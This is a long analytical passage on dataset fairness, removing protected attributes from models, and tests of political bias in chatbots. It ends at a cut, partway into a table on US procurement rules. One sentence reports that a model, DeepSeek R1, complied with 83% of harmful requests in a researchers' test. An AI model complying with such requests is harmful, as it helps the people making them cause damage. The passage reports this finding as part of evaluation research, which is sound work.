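A European lender can already use Article 4a, but the duties for credit scoring do not start until 2 December 2027. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A second omnibus would change data protection law. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, the member states agreed on their position in October, and the changes were still a proposal in late November.

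### What settles the matter in practice

Such detailed rules don't cover most datasets, so in principle their builders have a lot of freedom. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed 18 people who had helped create widely used datasets and found that limited time and money often determined their choices. One interviewee, who worked on a collection of videos of people assembling IKEA furniture, wanted a balance of men and women. But his team was short of time and money and didn't want to discard recordings, so it kept them all, and men were overrepresented.

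Sometimes nobody decides to exclude an attribute. Users of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, often ask its creators who the raters are, but the creators don't know. Someone who worked on TweetEval, which combines existing collections of tweets, said the team had not checked for certain biases because most of the collections had already been published.

In companies, lawyers often limit what dataset creators can publish. Orr and Crawford found that the lawyers rarely examined the data but imposed strict constraints, mainly to avoid liability. A creator of YFCC, a collection of photos and videos, recalled that "there was not much degree of freedom". Creators tended to hold the lawyers responsible for what a dataset contained and its users responsible for what happened next, although the creators had no practical way to make users obey the terms.

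*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* describes similar pressures on 30 curators who had tried to build fair datasets. Some criticised medical data for recording gender only as male or female, but curators felt they had to use such categories even when they disagreed with them. One curator left out every language except Spanish and Arabic for lack of training data. Another wanted annotators from varied backgrounds, but asking about the relevant attributes may be illegal in some countries. Commercial clients could also be an obstacle, wondering why they should care about the last 1% of their customers if a product worked for the other 99%.

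Neither study shows how common these problems are. The samples are small and mostly Western, and Orr and Crawford had trouble persuading company employees to talk. But the second study recruited people who cared about fairness and had worked on it, so builders with less interest probably compromise for cost and convenience at least as often.

Curators usually know more about the data than any legislator does, but their authority comes mainly from having collected it or from an employer's instructions. They answer to managers, clients and reviewers, and the people in the dataset may not know it exists.

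### Letting users choose

In recommender systems, another option is to let each user choose the attribute to exclude, as Kamishima and colleagues proposed. Users have obvious authority over their own reading, and they will notice if they dislike the result.

Letting users set the list themselves has practical difficulties. A service that offers 10 attributes has to support 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists. It also needs labels for every attribute, so someone has to collect political data before users can exclude politics. Many users will never open the settings, so they will get the company's default.

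### Communities that control their data

Some communities have taken control themselves. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster owned by five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of Māori to read phrases aloud to help it build a speech recognition program. About 2,500 people signed up and recorded more than 300 hours in 10 days. Te Hiku kept the recordings instead of releasing them as open data, and its licence restricts them to projects that benefit Māori. It also turned down companies that wanted the data. These choices meant giving up income it could have earned from the recordings and help from outside researchers who could have improved an open dataset.

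The Navajo Nation went further in 2002, when it suspended genetic research on its land because it was worried about misuse and had no policy for controlling samples. The ban kept samples out of projects the Nation had not approved, but it also excluded Navajo people from studies that might have improved their medical care. By 2017, with a cancer centre about to open on Navajo land, officials were considering whether to relax the ban.

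Both communities decided who could use their data, which is a broader power than choosing which attributes a model should ignore. Unlike most groups, they also had an institution with recognised authority to speak for its members. Speakers of African American Language have no such body, and neither do the lender's borrowers from group B.

### Unrepresentative participants and unelected experts

Without such an institution, a builder can hold a public meeting, but the people who attend may not be representative. Suppose group B has 2,000 members, and 400 of them strongly object to the use of postcodes. If 10% of the objectors attend and only 1% of the others do, the meeting has 40 objectors and 16 other people, so a view held by 20% of the group appears to have 71% support.

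This is a good reason not to treat the meeting as a vote. A random sample of the group would be much better for finding out what its members want. But participants can also contribute facts, which are useful even if the turnout isn't representative. For example, a single resident can tell the lender that a postcode boundary runs between two segregated streets, and the lender can check this. Organisers should therefore separate what participants know from what they prefer.

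One objection to letting experts set the list is that they have no mandate to do so. A statistician can measure how well a postcode predicts someone's group, but has no special authority to decide whether a slightly more accurate model is worth a larger gap in approval rates between groups. Legislators can solve part of this problem by setting the aim and leaving the measurement to experts. Article 10 roughly does this by specifying which harms providers must look for but not which test they must run.

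Elections do not fully resolve the complaint either, because a majority can leave a small group's attribute off the list for decades. A sensible compromise is to treat the legal list as a minimum. After hearing from the people affected, the builder can add attributes that matter for the dataset and let someone outside the team challenge the result.

### Writing the decision down

People can challenge a builder's decisions only if there is a record of them. The best-known format for such a record is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a document describing its properties and recommended uses. In a datasheet, the builder explains why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, how people should use it, and who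 distributes and maintains it. The builder also states whether the dataset identifies groups by age or gender and whether it contains sensitive information.

Those questions cover a dataset's contents better than the decision to leave something out. A useful record would also name the person who made that decision and the constraints they faced, as in this entry for the lender.

| Item | The lender's entry |
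|---|---|
| What it excluded, and from where | Group membership, from the model's inputs |
| Who decided, and on what authority | The head of credit, to comply with credit law |
| What it considered excluding but kept | Postcode, because removing it made predictions less accurate |
| Known proxies | Postcode, which identifies the right group for 80% of applicants |
| Data kept for audits | Group membership, in a separate file that two named analysts can open until a stated date |
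| Who took part, and who disagreed | 56 residents of group B, of whom 40 objected to postcodes |
| What cost or time ruled out | A survey of a random sample of group B |
| How to challenge it | Write to the lender's ombudsman before the yearly review |

Builders have a reason to leave the awkward entries blank. One dataset creator told Orr and Crawford in an interview that reviewers copy a paper's stated limitations into their reasons for rejecting it. Journals and regulators that want honest records should therefore penalise a missing entry more heavily than an admitted weakness.

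## What removing an attribute achieves

The lender recorded that it excluded group membership from its model but kept postcode, which correctly predicts the group of 80% of applicants. A builder who wants a model to ignore the attribute can also delete such proxies, cover the parts of a picture that show the attribute, or train the model to discard whatever reveals it. Each step removes more information about the attribute but may also remove information the builder wanted to keep.

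### Deleting a column

Suppose 400 of the 500 applicants from group A live in the north of the town, and 400 of the 500 from group B live in the south. As before, half of group A and 30% of group B repay, and within each group people repay equally often wherever they live.

| | From A | From B | Repay | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 230 of 500 | 46% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 170 of 500 | 34% |

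A model that uses the group column gives everyone in A a score of 50% and everyone in B a score of 30%. If the lender approves scores above 40%, it approves all of A and none of B. Without the group column, the model can still use postcode, so it scores northerners at 46% and southerners at 34%. The same cut-off now approves only northerners, who make up 80% of A and 20% of B.

Deleting the column cut the gap in approval rates from 100 points to 60. The remaining gap is still large, and nobody could find it by reading the list of features. The deletion also changed who is refused within each group. The 100 members of A who live in the south are now refused along with their neighbours, although they repay as often as the rest of A.

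### Deleting the proxies

The lender could also delete postcode. If no other useful columns remain, the model then gives every applicant the same pooled score of 40%.

A real file has more columns, and several weak proxies combined can identify an applicant's group almost as well as a strong one. Suppose three of them, such as bank branch, phone company and type of job, each identify the right group for 70% of applicants, and their errors are unrelated. The majority of the three will be right 78% of the time, almost as often as postcode is. The algorithm doesn't need any data on the groups to give weight to these columns, because they help to predict repayment.

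Some proxies are also useful in their own right. If members of group B have lower incomes, income is a proxy for group, but it also affects whether someone can afford the repayments. More generally, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) state in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that when the information worth keeping is statistically entangled with the attribute, removing the attribute completely also removes some of that information.

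A builder can at least measure how much the remaining columns reveal about group membership by training a second program to predict it from them. Researchers have done the same with photographs.

### Covering the person in a picture

Photographs have no gender column to delete, so some dataset builders cover the people in them. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Zhao and colleagues tested how well this works on two widely used collections, COCO and OpenImages. They trained a classifier to distinguish pictures of people labelled female from pictures of people labelled male. The labels reflect how people look to others, not how they describe themselves. For COCO, the researchers took the labels from words such as "woman" and "boys" in the captions. They then altered the pictures in various ways and trained new classifiers on each version.

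They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a random picture labelled female a higher score for "female" than a random picture labelled male, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect classifier gets 100%. In the lender's town, postcode alone has an AUC of 80%, because a random member of A lives in the north and a random member of B in the south 64% of the time, and they live in the same half 32% of the time, a tie that adds 16 percentage points.

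AUC is more informative than accuracy here because 69.2% of the COCO pictures have a male label. A program that always answered "male" would be right that often, but its AUC would be 50%.

| What the classifier could use (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person, on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of which of 80 kinds of object are present | 75.4% |
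| The background, with a rectangle covering the whole person | 70.8% |
| The size and position of that rectangle, and nothing else | 58.0% |
| The picture's average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

The classifier could do better than chance with three numbers per picture. The researchers think this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair driers with women.

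OpenImages gave similar results, with an AUC of 63.1% when a rectangle covered the person and 59.1% from average colour alone. A classifier trained on covered COCO pictures reached 60.7% on covered OpenImages pictures, so the cues are not specific to one dataset. Using equal numbers of male and female pictures hardly changed the results, so balancing the data would not have solved the problem.

Meister and colleagues write that a higher or lower AUC does not make a dataset more or less fair, and they don't claim that any of the cues causes harm. This caution is sensible, because their classifiers were trained to detect gender, while a program trained to find bicycles might ignore the same cues. An AUC of 58% is also a weak signal, since the classifier ranks 42 of every 100 pairs wrongly. The study does show that covering a person leaves plenty of information about gender in the picture.

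### Training against an adversary

Instead of choosing what to delete, a builder can let a program find it. In adversarial training, one network turns each case into a list of numbers, called a representation, and uses it to predict the target. A second network, the adversary, tries to guess the protected attribute from the same list. The first network then adjusts itself to minimise

L = L_target − λ × L_adversary,

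where each L on the right measures how badly a network does at its task, and λ sets how much the attribute matters. The first network gains by predicting the target well and by making the adversary fail. Both networks need examples with the attribute recorded, so a builder has to use the attribute in order to remove it.

Meister and colleagues examined a 2019 version that blacks out parts of a picture. Only 23.2% of the pixels it removed from COCO pictures belonged to people, and the rest came from the scene. Giraffes, trains and horses were among the animals and vehicles most likely to lose pixels. The researchers conclude that gender cannot be removed from such pictures without losing information that other tasks need.

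The 76.8% figure is less striking than it looks, because scenes take up most of a picture. People fill about 13% to 18% of the area in COCO images, so blacking out pixels at random would have taken 82% to 87% of them from the scene. The method concentrated on people only somewhat more than random removal would have. The study also counted removed pixels but did not measure how much worse a program became at recognising giraffes.

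### Later tests of removal

Another weakness of adversarial training is that defeating one adversary does not guarantee defeating the next. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested this on language models' representations of texts. The attribute to remove was gender in biographies and race in social media posts. After applying five earlier removal methods, including an adversarial one, they trained several new classifiers to guess the attribute and reported the most successful.

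Even after the researchers applied the best earlier method, the new classifiers beat chance by 12 to 14 percentage points if the language model had first been adapted to its task, and by 8 to 12 points if it had not.

Some of the earlier methods are linear, meaning they only remove patterns visible in weighted sums of the numbers. Suppose two columns contain yes-or-no answers. In group A, half the people answer yes to both questions and half answer no to both. In group B, half answer yes only to the first question and half answer yes only to the second. Each column is half yes in both groups, so a linear method finds nothing to remove, but a program that checks whether the two answers match can identify everyone's group.

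Akbari and colleagues designed their own method, Obliviator, to catch such patterns, and it brought the new classifiers down to about chance. With representations from an older model, BERT, predictions of people's professions became clearly worse as the method removed gender. The loss was mild with a newer model from DeepSeek and with the professions available during removal. The researchers suggest that the loss partly reflects how a given model mixes gender with profession, not a necessary link between them. Removal also harmed predictions more when the data were skewed, for example when one group wrote 80% of the happy posts and 20% of the sad ones.

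*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports still better results with a method that has two aims. The new representation should carry no information about the attribute, but the representation and the attribute together should be enough to rebuild the original. Simai and colleagues prove that a method that achieves both aims perfectly loses nothing except the attribute. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, and it does not guarantee that training will achieve both aims perfectly.

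Removal has therefore improved a good deal since 2022, at least for text. But if a lender's model receives only information that is independent of group, its approvals must be independent of group too. Complete removal therefore produces independence as well as blindness, which builders may not want. It causes the same mistakes that independence did, at least 100 per 1,000 applicants, even for a lender that could otherwise predict perfectly.

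### Questions that blindness gets wrong

For some tasks, ignoring the attribute is a mistake. The American military draft has applied to men but not to women, so a chatbot that treats the sexes alike will describe it wrongly. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward models for ignoring group differences. In their detailed table, the count is 32 of 40 components, because some benchmarks have more than one.

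The researchers built eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, the expected answer singles out a group for half of the questions and treats both groups alike for the other half. Four sets are about values, and four are about facts: the religions of countries, the make-up of occupations, American discrimination law and asylum claims. One legal question describes a shop that bans headwear and asks which item it might refuse to allow at an interview. The expected answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because employers must make reasonable allowance for religion.

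Wang and colleagues score the answers in two ways. DiffAware is the share of the first kind of question on which a model picks the expected group. CtxtAware measures whether the model singles out a group only when it should. It is the number of times the model correctly singles out a group, divided by that number plus the number of times it singles out a group when it should have treated both alike.

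For example, suppose a model picks the expected group on 600 of the 1,000 questions that have one, and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of the 1,000 questions that don't. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on DiffAware. Random guessing scores one-third on both.

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models tended to score higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

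The researchers then tried four published debiasing prompts on three of the larger models. One includes an instruction to make sure the answer is "unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, most of all on the value questions. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. Asylum questions were the exception, perhaps because the prompts made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but generally lowered CtxtAware.

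### Whose answers are correct

The factual questions have fairly clear answers, although the researchers had to choose cut-offs, such as how large a difference counts as overrepresentation. The answers to the value questions are much easier to dispute.

| Question set | An expected answer | The value behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Assuming that a wheelchair user didn't understand a lawyer is worse than assuming it of a man with a briefcase | Assumptions that fit a stereotype do more harm |
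| Statements | Saying that Africans take out loans to buy food is worse than saying it of Europeans | Offensive remarks do more harm if they reinforce a stereotype about a marginalised group |
| Occupations | Black Americans need a greater effort to increase their numbers among management analysts | Affirmative action is necessary to correct past discrimination |
| Cultural appropriation | A white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest with a cash prize | Exploiting another group's culture at its material expense is harmful |

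Someone who opposes affirmative action could understand the employment figures perfectly and still fail the third set. In another question, a conference wants a paid speaker on personal experience of the religious side of yoga. A Hindu and a Christian with similar experience apply, and the expected answer is to choose the Hindu. Many readers would say that either could be hired, particularly given their similar experience.

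Wang and colleagues state the value behind each set, advise against averaging the eight scores, and let users leave out sets they disagree with. A low score on the factual sets shows a lack of knowledge or an unwillingness to state it, while one on the value sets may only show disagreement. A reader can reject their moral criticism of colour-blindness and still accept the legal questions.

Scores also depend on how researchers format the questions. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the questions in 22 formats, for example with lettered or bulleted answers. GPT-5.5's DiffAware score stayed between 0.75 and 0.79 on the legal questions but ranged from 0.14 to 0.40 on the questions about harmful assumptions. Across all the models and question sets, format explained a median of 90% of the variation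 in a model's DiffAware score on a set. That variation is between repeated tests of the same model, so the models may still differ in quality, but small differences between their scores are weak evidence that one is better than another.

A low score doesn't prove that a model is unable to recognise differences, either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked ten models whether group membership should matter in a situation before asking for an answer. This two-step method got the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and value set. However, models often gave nearly the same reply to every question in the first step. On the affirmative action questions, several models said every time that group membership should matter, although the expected share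 was half. Some of the improvement may therefore come from singling out groups more often rather than from better judgement.

### When hiding an attribute works

Removing an attribute works best when a decision-maker would misuse it, the builder can remove every cue to it, and the decision doesn't require it. Hiding names from a human reviewer can meet these conditions. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names received about 50% more calls than similar ones with typically Black names. The employers could not have made this distinction without seeing the names.

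But hiding names can also hurt the groups it is meant to help. In a French experiment that began in 2009, employers who received anonymous CVs became less likely to interview applicants from immigrant families or poor neighbourhoods, relative to other applicants. The researchers concluded that many of these employers, who had volunteered for the experiment, had been treating such applicants relatively favourably when they could identify them. Whether anonymity helps a group therefore depends on what reviewers would have done with the information.

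Telling a reviewer to ignore an attribute is a poor substitute for hiding it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026), the reviewers are two language models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers wrote 65 requests for a decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also wrote a version of each request that mentioned neither.

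They measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no" and compared it with the model's answer to the blind version.

| Instruction | Average distance from the blind answer, Qwen | Average distance, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A distance of 3.85 is enough to turn an even chance of "yes" into a 98% chance. The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model would have given without the attribute. Both models still favoured Black people.

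Christian and Mazor found that it worked better to send the censored request to a fresh copy of the model, which couldn't use information it never received. But the models didn't censor reliably on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in only 30% of cases, and it left gendered pronouns in 78% of those requests. The researchers' own censored requests also contained unusually few clues to race or gender, because they were written from templates. A real CV might mention a women's football team or a historically Black college.

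Hiding the attribute does the most damage when the same record means different things for different groups. At the hospital that spends twice as much per illness on group A as on group B, a program that has each patient's group as an input can correct for the difference, but a program without that input has to treat any two patients with the same costs as equally ill.

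## Aiming for balance between political viewpoints

A chatbot can't answer questions about abortion or taxes without dealing with politics, so developers usually aim for balance, or equal weight for each viewpoint. Several companies test their models for balance, and the US government has started asking its suppliers for something similar. The companies and the government both have to decide which viewpoints to balance and where the middle is.

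### Is political neutrality impossible?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it.

Some of their arguments are philosophical. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, so it favours people who hold those values. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are a position too. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, since it favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully check whether an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the developer's intentions are hidden.

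Other arguments are practical. People write the training data and rate the model's answers, and their political leanings affect the model, often without their realizing it. A model's output is also partly random, so even a model that is neutral on average can give one person a slanted answer.

A moderate view is still a political position, but that doesn't rule out even-handed treatment. Suppose one user asks for the best case for a 10% income tax and another asks for the best case for a 40% tax. A model that tells them both that 25% would be better has taken a position, but it could write two equally strong essays without recommending any rate. Even-handedness depends on how the two answers compare, so the model doesn't need to find a neutral point between the two rates.

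Someone still has to choose which requests to compare. A user who wants to abolish income tax might object to a test that covers only rates of 10% and 40%, and no test can include every possible rate.

The argument about inaction shows that equal treatment can have unequal results. If voters have heard far more from one side, two equally good essays will probably leave that side ahead. A developer who wanted equal results would have to give the less-heard side more help, and the other side could reasonably call that bias. Equal treatment is also easier to check than results or intentions, because researchers can read both essays. The essays vary randomly, but researchers can still make a useful comparison by reading many pairs.

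Fisher and colleagues accept part of this. They say that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it, and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

They also give reasons for and against political neutrality. It respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and it suits questions on which reasonable people disagree and nobody can be sure who is right. But many people prefer a model that agrees with them, companies have a right to free speech, and a list of every viewpoint can overwhelm the reader. The quality of information may also differ between viewpoints, so equal coverage could repeat more false claims. This last objection seems the most serious. People's preference for agreement is a weak reason to provide it, since they may also want to know when they are wrong.

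### Eight partial substitutes

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Refusal, avoidance, reasonable pluralism and output transparency apply to single answers. Uniform neutrality, reflective neutrality and system transparency apply to a whole system, and neutrality through diversity applies to all the AI systems people can use. In the table, M(x) is system M's response to request x.

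| Approach | What it means | In symbols | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | M(x) = ∅ | Users may not learn things they need, such as their rights |
| Avoidance | It gives a related answer that is far enough from the one the user wants, y* | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | Even a related fact can seem to endorse one side |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all m reasonable viewpoints | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
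| Output transparency | It gives a biased answer with a description of the bias, b(i) | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | The answer may still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whatever it knows about the user (K or L) | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | Answers are less personal |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares their bias | User j gets Mⱼ | Users see fewer opposing views |
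| System transparency | The developer describes the system's overall bias, B(i) | Mᵢ, B(i) | The bias remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different biases | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | Users may get confusing, contradictory answers |

Some of these definitions conflict. Uniform neutrality is a form of independence, because the answer doesn't depend on who the user is. Reflective neutrality requires the answer to match the user's own views, which makes "neutral" an odd name for it.

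The formula for diversity is also too weak. Suppose researchers rate models from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right). Three models at −4, 0 and 4 have the same variance as three at −9, −5 and −1, although the second group has no model on the right. Fisher and colleagues clearly want more than variance, since they complain that most current models lean liberal.

They also tested which approach several models from 2024 and early 2025 took. They decided in advance how a model should handle each kind of question. For example, it should directly answer questions about how to vote, refuse harmful requests, and give several viewpoints on matters of political opinion. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of the opinion questions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side on 20.8% of them, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so on 8.1%. R1 also complied with 83% of the harmful requests, compared with 30% for Llama and none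 for GPT-4o.

The scores depend heavily on the researchers' decisions. They turned the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions and wanted direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of them, which counted against it, although doing the same on matters of opinion counted in its favour. The declaration includes a right to paid holidays, which some people would dispute, as well as a ban on slavery, which most people would agree needs no counterargument. GPT-4o's good results are also less convincing because it labelled all the answers itself, and human checkers agreed with only 75% of the labels in a small sample.

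### Testing with pairs of requests

Chatbot developers have more data and run their own tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests that differ only in political side, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks include essays, stories and jokes.

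Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade the answers.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic graded its competitors with its own model, which invites suspicion, but the grader didn't put Claude first. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but it doesn't show that the instructions define fairness correctly.

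According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, acting as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree. Claude, the other grader, marked such pairs down because that answer had not done what the user asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on how much substance a grader expects from an answer.

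The models also ran with different settings. Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before each conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's prompt includes instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so a gap of a few points between two companies' models is weak evidence that one is more even-handed than the other.

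Newer Claude models score near the top of the scale. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. A later Anthropic report on Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from funny stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. When models score this high, the test can still detect a serious decline, but it does little to distinguish good models from each other.

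### Testing with loaded questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests whether a model stays objective even when the user's question is politically slanted. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each: one neutral, two mildly slanted and two emotionally charged. On immigration, the charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative question is about why the military isn't stopping an invasion.

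GPT-5 then grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. Among the older models, o3 had the worst average, at 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did worse on charged questions, and charged liberal questions generally raised their scores more than charged conservative ones. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero.

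OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased, and if only 0.1% were political, up to 10% could be. OpenAI's researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than they had measured (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025).

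### The same chatbots in a newspaper's test

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested chatbots on about 30 controversial issues. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave exclusively left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Even Grok and Arya, which have a conservative or "anti-woke" reputation, leaned left more often than not.

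| | Anthropic | OpenAI | The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics | Questions on about 30 issues |
| Main sign of slant | Better help for one side | Any of five faults, such as stating political opinions | Arguments from only one side |
| A result for OpenAI | GPT-5 was even-handed in 89% of pairs | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones | GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases |
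| A result for Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs | Not tested | Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases |

These results would be compatible even if the tests had used the same version of the model. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage when users request them, but give three arguments in favour and none against when a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise. It would get full marks on a test of paired essays and fail a test of open questions.

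Open questions probably matter more to undecided people, who are the least likely to ask for one side's case. Someone choosing a chatbot to help write campaign speeches would learn more from the pairs. But OpenAI's test does count one-sided coverage as a fault, so its low scores are harder to reconcile with the Post's. The results may differ because OpenAI combines five faults into one number, so a model that rarely refuses or insults anyone can do well on average even if it often gives one-sided answers.

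Counting different faults together can also make results look worse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots failed on 90% of election questions. An answer failed if it had a problem with accuracy, bias or its choice of sources, so that figure doesn't show how many answers were politically slanted.

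### Choosing the issues and the midpoint

The choice of issues can change a score even if the chatbot and the grading stay the same. Suppose a chatbot gives only left-leaning arguments on 80% of social issues, such as abortion, and on 20% of economic ones, such as taxes. On a test with 20 social and 10 economic issues, it would give left-only answers on 18 of the 30, or 60%. With 10 social and 20 economic issues, it would do so on 12, or 40%. Researchers using these two tests could reach opposite conclusions about whether the chatbot usually leans left.

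Anthropic gives every pair of requests equal weight, but suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public. Such a test would reflect the public's priorities instead of balancing topics equally, and the weights would need regular updates. OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural debates, so an issue on which both parties agree might never appear, even if a minority strongly objects.

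A test also needs a midpoint. Suppose researchers place a chatbot's views on healthcare at 4 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). If they treat the middle of the scale as neutral, the chatbot leans left by one point. If they use the average voter instead, the same chatbot leans left in a country where the average is 6 and right in a country where it is 3. Universal public health insurance, for example, divides the parties in the United States, but nearly every party in Denmark supports it.

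Most published tests of chatbots' political bias use American politics. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish test, in which researchers asked models to take positions on statements from quizzes that help Danish voters compare candidates. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a similar test of seven chatbots with American quizzes. Quizzes make it easy to compare a chatbot with voters or candidates, but OpenAI objects that multiple-choice questions cover little of what people ask chatbots. A chatbot that picks a side when a quiz forces it to might present both sides in a normal conversation.

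Another way to find the midpoint is to ask users. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues found that people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. This method stops a company from declaring its own view of the centre neutral, but users can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias. If half of them wrongly believe that a vaccine causes a disease, an answer that treats the question as open might look more neutral than a correct one.

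A test of political balance needs a separate rule for questions of fact. Presenting two sides makes sense when people disagree about how much to spend on defence, but not when one side is wrong about how much the country spends now. Many political questions involve both facts and values, and people also disagree about which parts are factual.

None of these tests examines the training data. A model can give balanced answers even if its corpus contains more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, as the corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied did. Anthropic describes later training that rewards the model for showing certain traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Such training may be easier than balancing a billion web pages, and outsiders can read the list of traits and object to it. But if the corpus contains few good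 statements of a view, the model may still present that view badly.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Three later documents explain how agencies should apply the order or put related terms into contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) covers a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) covers a defence department memo and quotes the order's principles.

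| Document | What it requires on neutrality | What vendors have to do | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
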